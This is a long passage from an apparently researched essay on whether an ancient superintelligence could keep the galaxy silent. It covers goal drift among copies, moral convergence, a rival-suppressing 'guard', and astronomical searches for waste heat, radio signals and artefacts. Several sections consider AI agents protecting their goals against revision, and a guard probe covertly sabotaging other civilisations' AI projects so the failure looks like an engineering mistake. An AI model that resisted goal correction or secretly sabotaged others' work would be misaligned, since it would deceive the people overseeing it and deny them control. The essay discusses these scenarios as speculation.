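De Blanc's method works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would give full value to the new second square and about half to the middle one, so the agent would partly value a place it had never thought about. De Blanc's program also found different solutions depending on where it began its search, and no small adjustment could improve any of them. Two copies of a superintelligence could therefore start with identical goals, learn the same facts and settle on different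 translations without either making an error. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

Coacher's examples use words that would be much harder to translate than "right-hand end". A machine that wants its creators dead might have identified them by their body chemistry. It could later learn that they had copied some of their minds into computers, which have no body chemistry, or that survivors on another planet had evolved into a new species. It might also find that microbes had travelled between planets inside meteorites, and that its creators shared an ancestor with everything alive in several systems. It might then have a reason to sterilise Earth if shared ancestry counts as a connection to its creators, but not if only the original species counts. The word "creator" is hard to apply even to the machine itself, since the previous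 version of its program created the present one.

"Nature" is no easier to interpret. The makers might have meant everything that no one has built. But if the agent discovered that an earlier civilisation had seeded a planet with bacteria, which evolved over 3 billion years into forests and fish, it would have to decide whether the forests count as nature. It might also reason that civilisations are products of evolution, so their machines are as natural as a beaver's dam. The rule against interfering would then forbid it to stop a younger civilisation's self-replicating probes, even if they were taking apart every other living world. On an even broader reading, the agent is itself part of nature, so whatever it does is natural and the rule forbids nothing.

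Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's stored original could help here, because the agent could explain the new facts to it and ask what to do. But the original might not have an answer, and teaching it enough physics to understand the question could change it too. A goal that refers only to what the agent perceives would avoid the crisis, because the agent's sensors can stay the same while its theories change. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory for builders, who usually care about the outside world. Such a goal would also give the agent a reason to control what it perceives.

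### A thousand copies

Spreading out adds to these risks because every separate copy is another place where a mistake can happen. Suppose the agent has 1,000 copies around different stars, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of goal drift in any million years. A billion years is 1,000 such periods, so there are a million opportunities for drift in all. If they are independent, the chance that no copy ever drifts is

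(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.37.

If an agent rewrites itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million risk each time that its goals drift, there is a 63% chance that they drift at least once. To bring this down to 1%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 million. The same arithmetic applies to a group of copies that each face this risk once per period, if the number of copies multiplied by the number of periods is a million.

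In a made-up example, a superintelligence has a thousand copies, each with about a 0.1% chance of drifting from its original goal over a billion years. At least one will probably drift, but on average 999 will keep the goal. This assumes that the copies drift independently, which is a large assumption. If their program has a flaw that shows up only after 600 million years, they may all drift together, and comparing themselves with one another won't reveal it.

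The copies can check each other for slow drift despite the distances between them. A question and its answer take 200,000 years to cross the galaxy and return, so even the most distant pair could exchange five rounds in a million years. Sudden drift is more dangerous. Suppose a copy 100 light years away begins to want as many paperclips as possible. The news would take 100 years to arrive, and a response travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 1,000. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, robots turn Mercury into solar collectors in only 31 years. At that pace, the rebel copy would have the power of a star for more than a millennium before its first opponents reached it.

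Nine computers in one building can outvote a faulty one within microseconds, but if they were spread across nine stars, they might have to fight a war. An agent that fears its own copies therefore has a good reason to stay in one place, though a single site leaves it exposed to disasters. With the 53 sites from the last section and the same risk of drift per site, there is about a 5% chance that at least one drifts in a billion years. An agent could lower this risk by keeping one site active and the others switched off except for basic repairs, since a machine that doesn't learn or rewrite itself has few ways to drift. But if the active site had reinterpreted its goal before it was destroyed, the backup that replaced it would still hold the old interpretation.

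### Where drift would lead

A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, so a random error could in principle lead to almost any goal. Most random errors would probably damage the machine without giving it a coherent new goal. We could predict where a billion years of drift would end only if some further process favoured particular goals.

Selection among copies is one such process. A copy that drifts towards making more copies passes its new goal on, while one that drifts towards idleness leaves no descendants. The descendants can't keep doubling forever because, as Vallstrom notes, every copy takes up space. But even slow probes can cross the galaxy in a small part of a billion years, so expansionists could soon outnumber the copies that hadn't expanded. If one drift in 100 is towards making more copies, the thousand copies above have about a 1% chance of producing an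 expansionist in a billion years.

Selection requires several active copies that differ in their goals, pass on those differences and multiply at different rates. The copies that keep the original goals must also fail to stop the others. A lone agent at one site meets none of these conditions, and good error correction removes most of the differences even among many copies. An agent that wanted to remain small could weaken selection further by building copies that cannot reproduce.

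Vallstrom expects selection to favour cooperation instead. In his example, hunter-gatherers depend on luck, and a hunter who has caught more than she can use shares it with one who has caught nothing. The other hunter returns the favour when their luck is reversed, so both survive, while a hunter who refuses to share starves when her own luck turns. The example is fairly realistic, since Hadza hunters in Tanzania caught large game on only about one in 37 hunting days in the wet season. Vallstrom thinks diminishing returns make sharing easier, because a wealthy agent gives up very little by helping. He extends the argument to artificial agents that meet the conditions for evolution.

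Vallstrom's evidence about wealth and cooperation is mixed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People reject unfair offers less often as the sum grows, which he counts as cooperation. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, people offer a smaller share as the sum grows. The dictator game is the closer comparison for a superintelligence that meets a much weaker species.

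A lone agent has nobody to share with, so this kind of selection can't make it cooperative. It might have preserved cooperative goals that it got from its makers or developed when it had rivals. If it has copies, they might evolve to help one another after disasters, as long as those that help do better than those that refuse. But this would give them no reason to be kind to us, since we have nothing to offer in return.

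Moral reflection could change the goals of even an agent with no copies or competitors. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts Hume's view, that learning about the world doesn't change what we fundamentally want, with a view it attributes to Kant, that rational beings who learn enough will come to want the same things. One way this might happen, it suggests, starts with every rational agent wanting knowledge, because it helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe completely, superintelligences might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and freely give up their earlier goals to follow it.

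A reader commented that Hume never denied that facts can change desires. If you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass contains gasoline, you no longer want to drink it, but you still want gin. Likewise, an old superintelligence might hide for 500 million years, then conclude that there are no hunters and come into the open, with its final goals unchanged. A change in its behaviour would therefore not prove that its goals had drifted.

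Moral convergence requires moral truths that the agent can discover, and knowing them must change its final goals. The Oxford University Press essay limits the idea to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and allows that a machine could be extremely effective without any of these. The agent must also let the change happen. A realistic agent that foresaw that some line of inquiry would make it abandon its goal of making paperclips would have a reason to avoid the inquiry or protect its goals from the result. Its goals would then change only if it failed to foresee a truth's effect, or if the truth was so compelling that the agent could no longer resist once it understood.

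Even if all superintelligences converged on the same values, those values might not favour us, according to the essay. They might discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant. Convergence would not necessarily make them quiet either. If the moral truth is that the universe should contain as many happy minds as possible, an agent that learned it a billion years ago should have put energy collectors around the stars by now. If the truth is that every world should develop undisturbed, the agent would have left the stars alone.

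## Whether one exception would break the silence

According to the one-exception objection, a motive can't explain the silence if even one visible agent doesn't share it. An agent could keep its goals and stay quiet for a billion years, and the galaxy would still look occupied if one of its neighbours behaved differently. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques* (Forgan, 2016) applies this objection to the zoo hypothesis, pointing out that a single message or spacecraft could break an agreement to keep Earth isolated.

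The objection gets stronger as the number of superintelligences grows. Suppose each has a 99% chance of being quiet, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are quiet is 37% for a hundred and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. For a thousand to have an even chance of all being quiet, each could have no more than about a one in 1,400 chance of being visible.

Restraint, contentment and waiting are open to this objection, because an agent that leaves the stars alone does nothing to stop others from using them. The same is true of an agent that only hides, or one that stops after killing its creators. A hunter is different because, as Lane points out, if just one civilisation in the galaxy believed the dark forest argument, all the others would live in a dark forest whether they believed it or not.

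But a hunter would have to be close to its targets, because one that stayed at home would often be too late. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light years from the hunter begins to spread at 1% of light speed. The news takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed takes another 10,000. By then the civilisation has spread 110 light years in every direction, across a region containing more than 10,000 stars.

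Coacher's question assumes only one superintelligence. If no other has ever existed in the galaxy, the objection fails because there is no other to be the exception. If superintelligences are more common, anyone who keeps Coacher's assumption has to explain why all the others are quiet too. The usual explanation is that the first one had such a long head start that it could decide what happened to the rest.

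### The first agent's head start

Suppose that *N* civilisations build superintelligences at random times over 5 billion years. The *N* dates divide the period into *N* + 1 intervals of equal average length, so the expected gap between the first and the second is

5 billion / (*N* + 1) years.

A probe at 1% of light speed crosses the galaxy in 10 million years. The expected gap is longer than that as long as *N* is below about 500. But the average hides a lot of variation. The chance that the gap exceeds 10 million years is (1 − 10/5,000)^*N*, which gives the following:

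| Superintelligences (*N*) | Average gap | Chance that it exceeds 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 455 million years | 98% |
| 100 | 50 million years | 82% |
| 500 | 10 million years | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5 million years | 14% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 years | 2 in a billion |

The first agent has better than even odds of crossing in time only if *N* is at most 346. Probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would raise the limit of 500 to about 5,000. The first agent also doesn't have to finish its crossing before the second one appears, as long as it reaches each newcomer in time. Two random points in the galaxy's disc are on average about 45,000 light years apart, so a typical journey at 1% of light speed takes 4.5 million years. If *N* were below about 1,100, on average fewer than one newcomer would start before the first agent's probes arrived.

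These limits are low compared with optimistic estimates of how many civilisations there have been. On Garrett's figures, a civilisation arises every century, or 50 million in 5 billion years. The first superintelligence could then expect a lead of 10 million years only if fewer than one civilisation in 100,000 ever built one.

The result also depends on the dates being evenly spread. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) simulated the gaps between early civilisations and found very long periods in which the first ones could have had the galaxy to themselves. It drew the dates from a bell curve, on which very early dates are rare, so the first civilisation tends to be far ahead of the second. If the dates of 10,000 civilisations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, the first leads the second by about 370 million years on average.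 If they are spread evenly over 5 billion years, the average lead is only half a million years.

Forgan defends the bell curve with the central limit theorem, which says roughly that a quantity made up of many independent contributions tends to follow a bell curve. But the theorem describes the middle of the distribution much better than its extremes, and the first civilisation is the most extreme case. So we can't assume that the first civilisation in a crowded galaxy would have a lead of hundreds of millions of years.

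### Forgan's simulations of a shared culture

A head start might let the first civilisation influence all the others, so that they came to share its reasons for staying quiet. In an earlier paper, Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilisation could pass on its culture to the next. For each consecutive pair he calculated

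*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²,

where *t* is the time between them, *d* is the distance and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is negative, the second civilisation develops before a signal from the first can reach it. If they are 30,000 light years apart and the second arises 20,000 years after the first, for example, the signal arrives 10,000 years too late.

In Forgan's simplest model, *H* kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. He then used a more realistic simulation of the galaxy's stars and planets. Even when he made civilisations rare, with gaps of up to about 300 million years, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. In a more crowded galaxy it broke far more often.

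In his 2016 paper, he examined how many separate cultures would form. He placed civilisations in a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy and made the earliest one the leader of a group. Any later civilisation joined if the leader's signals could reach it before it became advanced and both were around to communicate. The earliest civilisation left over then started a second group, and so on.

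Forgan first gave civilisations an average lifetime of 100,000 years. When their dates of origin had a standard deviation of only 1 million years, more than 1,000 civilisations still formed about three groups. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, nearly every civilisation formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. A set of 500 civilisations formed a single group only if their average lifetime was more than about 250,000 years. He concludes that the galaxy would have one culture only if all civilisations lasted much longer than a million years and arose close together in time.

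This seems to contradict Hair, whose argument requires the first civilisation to arise long before the others. The difference comes from how long civilisations last. If the first one dies out after 100,000 years and the next arises several million years later, nobody is left to pass on its culture, whereas a first civilisation that never dies has more time to prepare when the gap is longer.

Forgan allows for this exception in his earlier paper. A civilisation that lasted long enough could repair the chain wherever it broke, though he thinks one is unlikely to arise early on. In his later paper, he concludes that even a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would fail to unite the galaxy. But he reached that conclusion by letting lifetimes vary widely around a low average, so the first civilisation isn't guaranteed to be the one that lasts. In his ring, no two civilisations can be more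 than about 65,000 light years apart. Once an immortal first agent is 65,000 years old, its signals will reach every later civilisation in time, so by Forgan's rule they all join its group. Coacher's question assumes an agent much older than that.

Later agents could hear from the first one and still not obey it. Forgan notes that a group's customs can change as new members join, and that the group might abandon a treaty it once took seriously. If the galaxy has a single culture, he thinks someone most likely imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of the others. The first agent would therefore have to want to control its successors and be able to do so.

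### An agent that prevents rivals

An agent that visibly fills space, like the "grabby" civilisations in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), stops rivals without having to look for them, because none can arise in the territory it holds. A quiet agent leaves living planets alone, so new civilisations can still develop on them. If it wants the silence to continue, it must deliberately stop some of these civilisations.

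A commenter on *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy* imagined a machine built to suppress unfriendly AIs quietly. That machine would do so because its makers told it to, but another agent could do the same to protect its other goals, since a rival could threaten almost any of them. Even a machine that needed only a few terawatts would have a reason to stop a neighbour from dismantling its star.

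A superintelligence that guards against rivals would explain why others are quiet, but not why the guard itself is. If it also wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would use the stars after securing them. If it wanted only to minimise the chance of a rival, then, like a superintelligence that killed its creators and had no rule for when to stop, it might sterilise every living planet to be sure. So a quiet guard needs a limit on the risk it must prevent, and a reason to leave worlds intact.

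The guard would also need stations nearly everywhere. Suppose a civilisation takes 150 years to get from its first radio signals to a superintelligence. For each light year between the civilisation and the nearest station, the signals take one year to arrive and a probe sent back at a tenth of light speed takes ten. The station must therefore be within about 13.6 light years to stop the civilisation in time. Covering a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick would take at least 750 million stations.

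If the guard waited until the new superintelligence had started to build, it would have even less time. Armstrong and Sandberg's robots use up Mercury in 31 years, so help would have to come from less than 3 light years away. The nearest star to the Sun is more than 4 light years away, so the guard would need a probe in the Solar System already.

The superintelligence could save probes by watching only planets that show signs of life, which it could identify billions of years before a civilisation arose there. If one star in a thousand has such a planet, it would need 250 million probes. At 10 kilograms each and 1% of light speed, they would have as much kinetic energy as human civilisation uses in about 18 years, so energy is no obstacle. This approach would miss life hidden under ice, and the superintelligence would need some other defence against rivals arriving from outside. The larger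 problem is that each probe would have to make decisions by itself, and one whose goals drifted could break the silence itself.

### When the guard should act

The guard could interfere with a civilisation when it builds its first computers, just before it completes a superintelligence, or only after the new agent has shown what it wants. Acting early is safest for the guard, but it disrupts civilisations that would never have built anything dangerous. Waiting spares more of them but gives a rival a chance to escape.

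The guard can't fail often. Suppose 500 civilisations reach this point and the guard has a 99% chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 150. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, it must fail less than once in 50,000 attempts. The one-exception objection therefore applies to the guard too, and gives it a strong reason to act before a superintelligence is running.

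A probe already in the right system could still wait until quite late. It could study the project from inside the civilisation's computers, then make it fail in a way that looked like an ordinary engineering mistake. Or it could alter the new machine's goal so that the machine worked well at home but never expanded. Either would disturb the planet much less than destroying it, and the inhabitants might never find out why their project had failed.

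The guard would also need to know which machines to stop. A machine could serve its makers perfectly and still be dangerous to everyone else, if its makers wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people. A machine that killed its makers and then switched itself off would be unfriendly to them but no threat to the guard. If the guard's makers used the word "unfriendly" without saying to whom, the guard might protect the silence or it might protect young civilisations from their own machines, and those two goals could require opposite decisions.

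### Norms among distant agents

A galaxy might also stay quiet because its agents all follow the same norms, even though none controls the others. Bostrom (2024) considers norms on the largest possible scale in a draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate reality as a whole. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a simulation we live in.

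Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. He is much less sure that any others exist in the part we can observe. The host might therefore have no members in the Milky Way, but an agent here could still care what it wanted.

Norms could develop through contact, much as they do among people. Advanced agents might also come to share goals independently, either because sufficiently enlightened minds agree or because societies with good AI advisers tend to settle on similar values. Bostrom suggests that when civilisations fail to give their machines the intended goals, the failures might mostly lead to the same goal. Lastly, he suggests that agents might predict one another's choices and take those predictions into account when making their own, as in the trade for "cookies" that he proposed in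 2014.

Suppose an agent would lose 1 unit of value by leaving the stars alone, and would gain 0.05 units for each of 100 distant agents that did the same. It can't affect their decisions, but if they reason as it does, its own restraint may be evidence that they will be restrained too. If it expects 30 more of them to hold back when it does, the expected gain is 1.5 units, which is more than it loses, so it should hold back. If it expects fewer than 20 more to do so, it should use the stars. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would use them however similarly the others reasoned.

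This kind of cooperation requires agents that can predict one another, have lasting preferences about distant places, accept similar theories of rational choice, and can work out the norms without asking anyone. An agent that lacks any of these could be the exception. For example, it might understand the norms but care only about what happens nearby. Norms might make exceptions rarer, but in a galaxy with thousands of superintelligences, exceptions would have to be extremely rare for the silence to last.

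Contact would make it possible to punish offenders. A norm against using the stars would be easy to monitor, because waste heat would reveal a violation. But the evidence could take tens of thousands of years to reach an enforcer, and any response would take longer. Enforcers could avoid this delay by keeping probes near every star, but then they would be guarding the stars rather than relying on a shared norm. A rule that holds only because one much stronger agent can impose it is not really a shared norm either.

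Bostrom doesn't offer the host as an explanation of the silence. He suggests that a good cosmic citizen would respect the host's preferences, cooperate with others and perhaps be allowed to use some of its resources as it liked. These norms wouldn't necessarily produce silence, since a galaxy whose inhabitants followed them and divided up the stars fairly could still glow in the infrared.

The host might even want us to build a superintelligence. People know little about cosmic norms and can do little beyond Earth, but a superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them. Bostrom thinks the host would care less about the machine's exact goals than about how cooperative it was, which might depend partly on whether a limited amount of resources could satisfy it. He thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy this way, since most of us would choose one galaxy for certain over a 1%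 chance of 100 galaxies. A guard with the same priorities might let us finish our machine and step in only if it wanted everything.

### Hanson's conjecture about a related civilisation

*On UFO as aliens priors* (Hanson, 2021) suggests a smaller group of civilisations for a guard to watch. Hanson supposes that life began on a very rare planet, which he calls Eden, and that rocks carried it to the cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed, where it spread to most of the stars. In this scenario, a civilisation arose around one of them long before humans existed, found simple life on Earth and travelled here to wait. It forbids its own members to expand visibly and is ready to stop us from doing so, but it doesn't kill us.

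The conjecture avoids much of the one-exception objection. If getting from dead matter to life that can spread is by far the hardest step, unrelated civilisations are very far apart, and only the few that share our origin need watching. A civilisation also has some reason to ban expansion, since its distant colonies might become threats to one another, and it might have built a superintelligence to enforce the ban.

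Hanson was trying to estimate how plausible it is that some UFOs are alien craft, before looking at any reports of them. He gives each of four steps at least a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones happened:

1. Life reached Earth from elsewhere while the Sun was still in its original cluster.
2. A related star produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation stopped itself from expanding, tried to stop its relatives and came here to enforce the ban.
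4. While it waits, it causes or allows the sort of encounters that people report as UFOs.

Multiplying them gives at least one in 10,000. In a later post, *Aliens are not crazy unlikely*, he puts the figure at roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Coacher's agent leaves no evidence, so it doesn't need the fourth step, and the first three give at least one in 1,000.

These are judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each of the first three steps had a 1% chance instead, the answer would be one in a million. A reader of Hanson's first post objected that if we have no idea what aliens want, we should think any very specific plan extremely unlikely, because it is one of an enormous number of possibilities. Hanson replied that human societies often do things that seem to work against their own interests, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. That is a good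 reason not to rule out the third step, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 10%. The civilisation must want to prevent expansion enough to travel between stars to stop it, yet be willing to leave its potential rivals alive for hundreds of millions of years.

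## What searches have ruled out

We would have noticed an agent that had enclosed most of the galaxy's stars, but a guard like the one Hanson imagines could be waiting in the Solar System now without our knowing. Whether we can rule out anything between these extremes depends on where astronomers have looked and how faint a trace they could have found.

### Heat from whole galaxies

An agent that captured much of a galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for such galaxies in the all-sky infrared survey by NASA's WISE satellite. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright and colleagues, 2014) shows how to convert infrared brightness into a limit on energy use. In the third paper of that series, Griffith and colleagues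 (2015) examined about 100,000 sources that WISE saw as more than points. They found no galaxy that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and they expected the limit to fall to 50% after they checked 50 unusually bright cases.

These limits were loose because interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. Radio telescopes can help distinguish this dust from waste heat. In ordinary galaxies, the young stars that warm the dust also lead to radio emission, so infrared and radio rise together, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) applied this test to the G-HAT galaxies and concluded that civilisations using a whole galaxy's energy are very rare, if they exist at all.

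The most careful limits now come from Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in the fifth G-HAT paper. They modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 wavelength bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, as the sum of stars, gas, dust and a central black hole. They then added a swarm of collectors that absorbs a share α of the starlight and gives it all off as heat at some temperature. The model with a swarm fitted none of the galaxies better than the model without one, after a penalty for its two extra parameters.

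To find out what they could have missed, they added artificial swarms at 300 K to the real measurements and ran the analysis again. They recovered half of the swarms in elliptical galaxies, most of which have little dust, when α was 4 to 5%. In dusty spirals like the Milky Way, α had to be about 20%. At 25% they recovered 112 of the 129 swarms. If a fraction *f* of galaxies really had swarms that large, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *f*)¹¹², which falls to 5% when

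*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/112) ≈ 2.6%.

At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of such galaxies have a swarm taking a quarter of their light. The limit for swarms taking 5% is weaker, at 14.6%, because the method could detect swarms that small in only 19 of the galaxies.

In a galaxy with 250 billion stars, a fifth of the light equals the output of 50 billion average stars. An agent could occupy far more stars than its share of the light suggests, because a few bright stars supply most of a galaxy's light. The astronomer Brian Lacki has pointed out that the dim, long-lived stars are better sources of lasting energy. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on our part of the Milky Way. If we enclosed the Sun completely, the signal would be about ten times too weak. The astronomer would notice us with confidence only after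 we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light years.

Some galaxies are much harder to test because dust heated by a feeding black hole can look almost exactly like a swarm. For these galaxies, the limit on α is only 50 to 70%. In one of them, M77, the model assigned 18% of the starlight to a swarm. When Curtis and colleagues cut out the centre, where the black hole is, the figure fell to 10% and was consistent with zero. They therefore recommend looking at the outskirts of quiet galaxies. In a promising case, a spectrum could help distinguish a swarm from ordinary dust, because dust reddens the light of glowing gas behind it and a swarm close around the stars doesn't.

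The searches leave a larger gap at low temperatures. The limits apply only above about 100 K, the temperature of a shell around the Sun at 15 times Earth's distance. Below about 25 K, a swarm would emit outside all 24 bands. Lacki searched Planck satellite data for completely enclosed galaxies radiating just above the temperature of the cosmic background, and found none among roughly three million. But nobody has comparable limits for galaxies only partly enclosed by cold machinery. The proposed PRIMA observatory would help most here because it would measure wavelengths from 24 to 261 micrometres.

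Huang and colleagues published apparently tighter limits in 2026, of 1.7 to 2.9% for about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that Huang's group assumed a standard stellar brightness for every galaxy and left out the dusty galaxies, in which a swarm would be hardest to recognise. It would be better to run the full model on the roughly 10 million galaxies with suitable measurements, which Curtis and colleagues plan to do with faster software.

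### Heat from single stars

Coacher's agent is in our own galaxy, where astronomers can check stars one at a time. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years, using Gaia satellite positions and WISE infrared brightness measurements. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported seven candidates, labelled A to G. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and all gave off excess light at 12 and 22 micrometres, as they would if collectors at 100 to 300 K partly surrounded them.

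At these wavelengths, WISE merges objects 6 to 12 arcseconds apart, so a distant galaxy almost behind a star can look like heat from the star. Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, matched radio sources to A, B and G. Their sharper radio images, published in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole, about 5 arcseconds from the star.

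Among 5 million stars, there are many chances for such alignments. Circles with a radius of 5 arcseconds around all of them would cover about 30 square degrees of sky, so seven alignments need an average of only one suitable galaxy per 4 square degrees. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that hot, dust-covered galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates.

The project later added three more candidates, H, I and J. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked every candidate except G by comparing the star's position with the centre of the infrared light. In C, the infrared came from within half an arcsecond of a faint galaxy, 3.6 arcseconds from the star. B was also clearly contaminated, and A showed suggestive signs of it. The evidence of contamination was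 ambiguous for E, F, H and J, and weakest for D and I.

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) have since shown that archival data can do little to rule out background galaxies. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used JWST to observe candidates D and E and traced the extra infrared of both to background galaxies, even though D had the smallest offset of all the candidates. The third *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) describes the candidates as otherwise ordinary red dwarfs and treats background galaxies as the leading explanation. No galaxy has been identified for candidate I, and it is not in the JWST programme. It is the obvious next target, though its signal at 12 micrometres is barely above the noise.

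According to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), if the original seven candidates are all false alarms, then with 95% confidence fewer than 6.7 stars in 10 million have swarms that this search could detect. That would allow up to about 170,000 such stars in the Milky Way. The limit is strong for an agent that has spread evenly through the galaxy, but the sample contains only one star in 50,000, so a single enclosed star would very probably not be in it.

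The share of a star's light that an agent could capture unseen depends on the star and its distance. WISE could reliably detect about 6 thousandths of a jansky (a unit of brightness) at 22 micrometres. By a rough calculation, a swarm at 300 K around a Sun-like star 650 light years away would be that bright if it captured about 0.2% of the star's light. Around a red dwarf at the same distance with 3% of the Sun's power, the swarm would have to capture about 8%. Even 0.2% of the Sun's output is nearly 40 billion times the power human civilisation uses.

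For the nearest stars, the star's own infrared light limits how small a swarm we can detect. A swarm at 300 K that took one ten-thousandth of a Sun-like star's light would add about 21% to the star's brightness at 22 micrometres, which we could measure but might attribute to dust. A swarm that took one hundred-thousandth would add only 2%, about the measurement uncertainty. A thinly spread machine like De Visscher's could therefore take one hundred-thousandth of the light from every star in the galaxy, as much power as 2.5 million average stars give off, without making any of them look unusual. Colder swarms could take more without being noticed.

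Future searches could also look for stars completely hidden by their collectors. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that JWST could detect full shells around white dwarfs and red dwarfs within about 330 light years, though astronomers would have to know where to point it.

### Radio and laser signals

Astronomers state radio limits as the power a transmitter would need to be detected if it broadcast equally in all directions. A dish aimed at Earth could produce the same signal with much less power. The received signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a telescope's limit differs from star to star.

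Most radio searches look for signals only a few hertz wide. Natural sources rarely produce these, and a narrow channel lets in little noise. Searchers have to guess that the sender concentrates its power this way, and they need about a billion channels to cover 3 gigahertz. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) argues for using ordinary sky surveys as well, because old Sun-like stars don't appear in them, so any that did would attract attention at once.

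Recent searches of both kinds have found no accepted signal:

| Search | Targets | Weakest transmitter it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| VLA Sky Survey, wide band | 210,191 nearby stars | 8 × 10¹⁷ watts at the typical distance |
| FAST telescope, narrow band | Five globular clusters, several hundred thousand stars | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts |
| OVRO-LWA, low frequencies | All the sky it can see | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts at 33 light years, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ at 3,300 |

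The first row comes from *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026). Its limit is 40,000 times human civilisation's power use. The survey detected steady radio emission from seven of the 46,206 stars in its main group, which includes stars like the Sun. Even if we count all seven as possible transmitters, fewer than 2.8 stars in 10,000 could have one bright enough to detect. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) reaches a lower power at much greater distances, but it observed each spot for only about a minute.

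These searches would miss ordinary radio leakage. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) calculates that its instrument could detect radars like our early-warning systems only out to the edge of the Solar System, well short of the nearest star. The Square Kilometre Array, now under construction, would improve on this the most. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) cites estimates that the array might detect radio leakage like Earth's from up to 650 light years away, and planetary radar from several thousand.

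Searches can also miss signals because of timing. Finding nothing rules out persistent signals from the stars observed, at the frequencies observed, but not intermittent ones (*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, 2025). If a beacon pointed at Earth for one hour a year, a one-minute observation would have roughly a one-in-9,000 chance of catching it. *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (Haqq-Misra, 2026) repeats a well-known estimate that if the possible range of signals were the oceans, radio searches would have covered about a small swimming pool.

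Laser searches can detect lasers of modest power, provided that the beam hits Earth. In 2017 Nathaniel Tellis and Geoffrey Marcy examined the spectra of 5,600 stars and found no laser light. They could have detected lasers of between 3 kilowatts and 13 megawatts, depending on the star and the colour, if the sender had aimed them at Earth through a 10-metre telescope. But after ten light years, a beam from such a telescope at a wavelength of 1 micrometre is only about 23 million kilometres wide, less than a sixth of the distance from Earth to the Sun. An agent could therefore send messages between its own stations for a billion years without a beam ever crossing Earth.

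### Machines in the Solar System

An agent that sends no signals might still have left artefacts nearby. Crawford points out that a search for artefacts can find traces from any time in the Solar System's 4.5 billion years, whereas a search for signals works only if the sender was transmitting at the right time for the signal to reach us now. Abandoned swarms may not last long, since their parts would collide and grind each other down.

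*A glint in the eye* (2021) found that very few observing programmes had tested whether the Solar System contains alien artefacts. NASA's report of a workshop on technosignatures (2018) said that spacecraft images exclude cities and other kilometre-scale structures on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes had also used telescopes to search the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where small objects can keep a steady position relative to both bodies. They excluded objects larger than 1 to 10 metres that reflect at least a tenth of the light falling on them. According to the NASA report, no other search for artificial objects in orbit around the Sun or its planets was known.

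Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, considered probes 1 to 10 metres across. They thought we might be able to rule one out on Earth's surface, but that nobody had examined the rest of the Solar System closely enough to do the same there. The sharpest orbital images of the Moon show details about half a metre wide. A probe 1 metre across would fill about four pixels in such an image and look like a boulder. One 10 metres across should be recognisable if it stood in the open and someone examined the right picture. A probe buried under a few metres of soil could be even larger and still go unseen.

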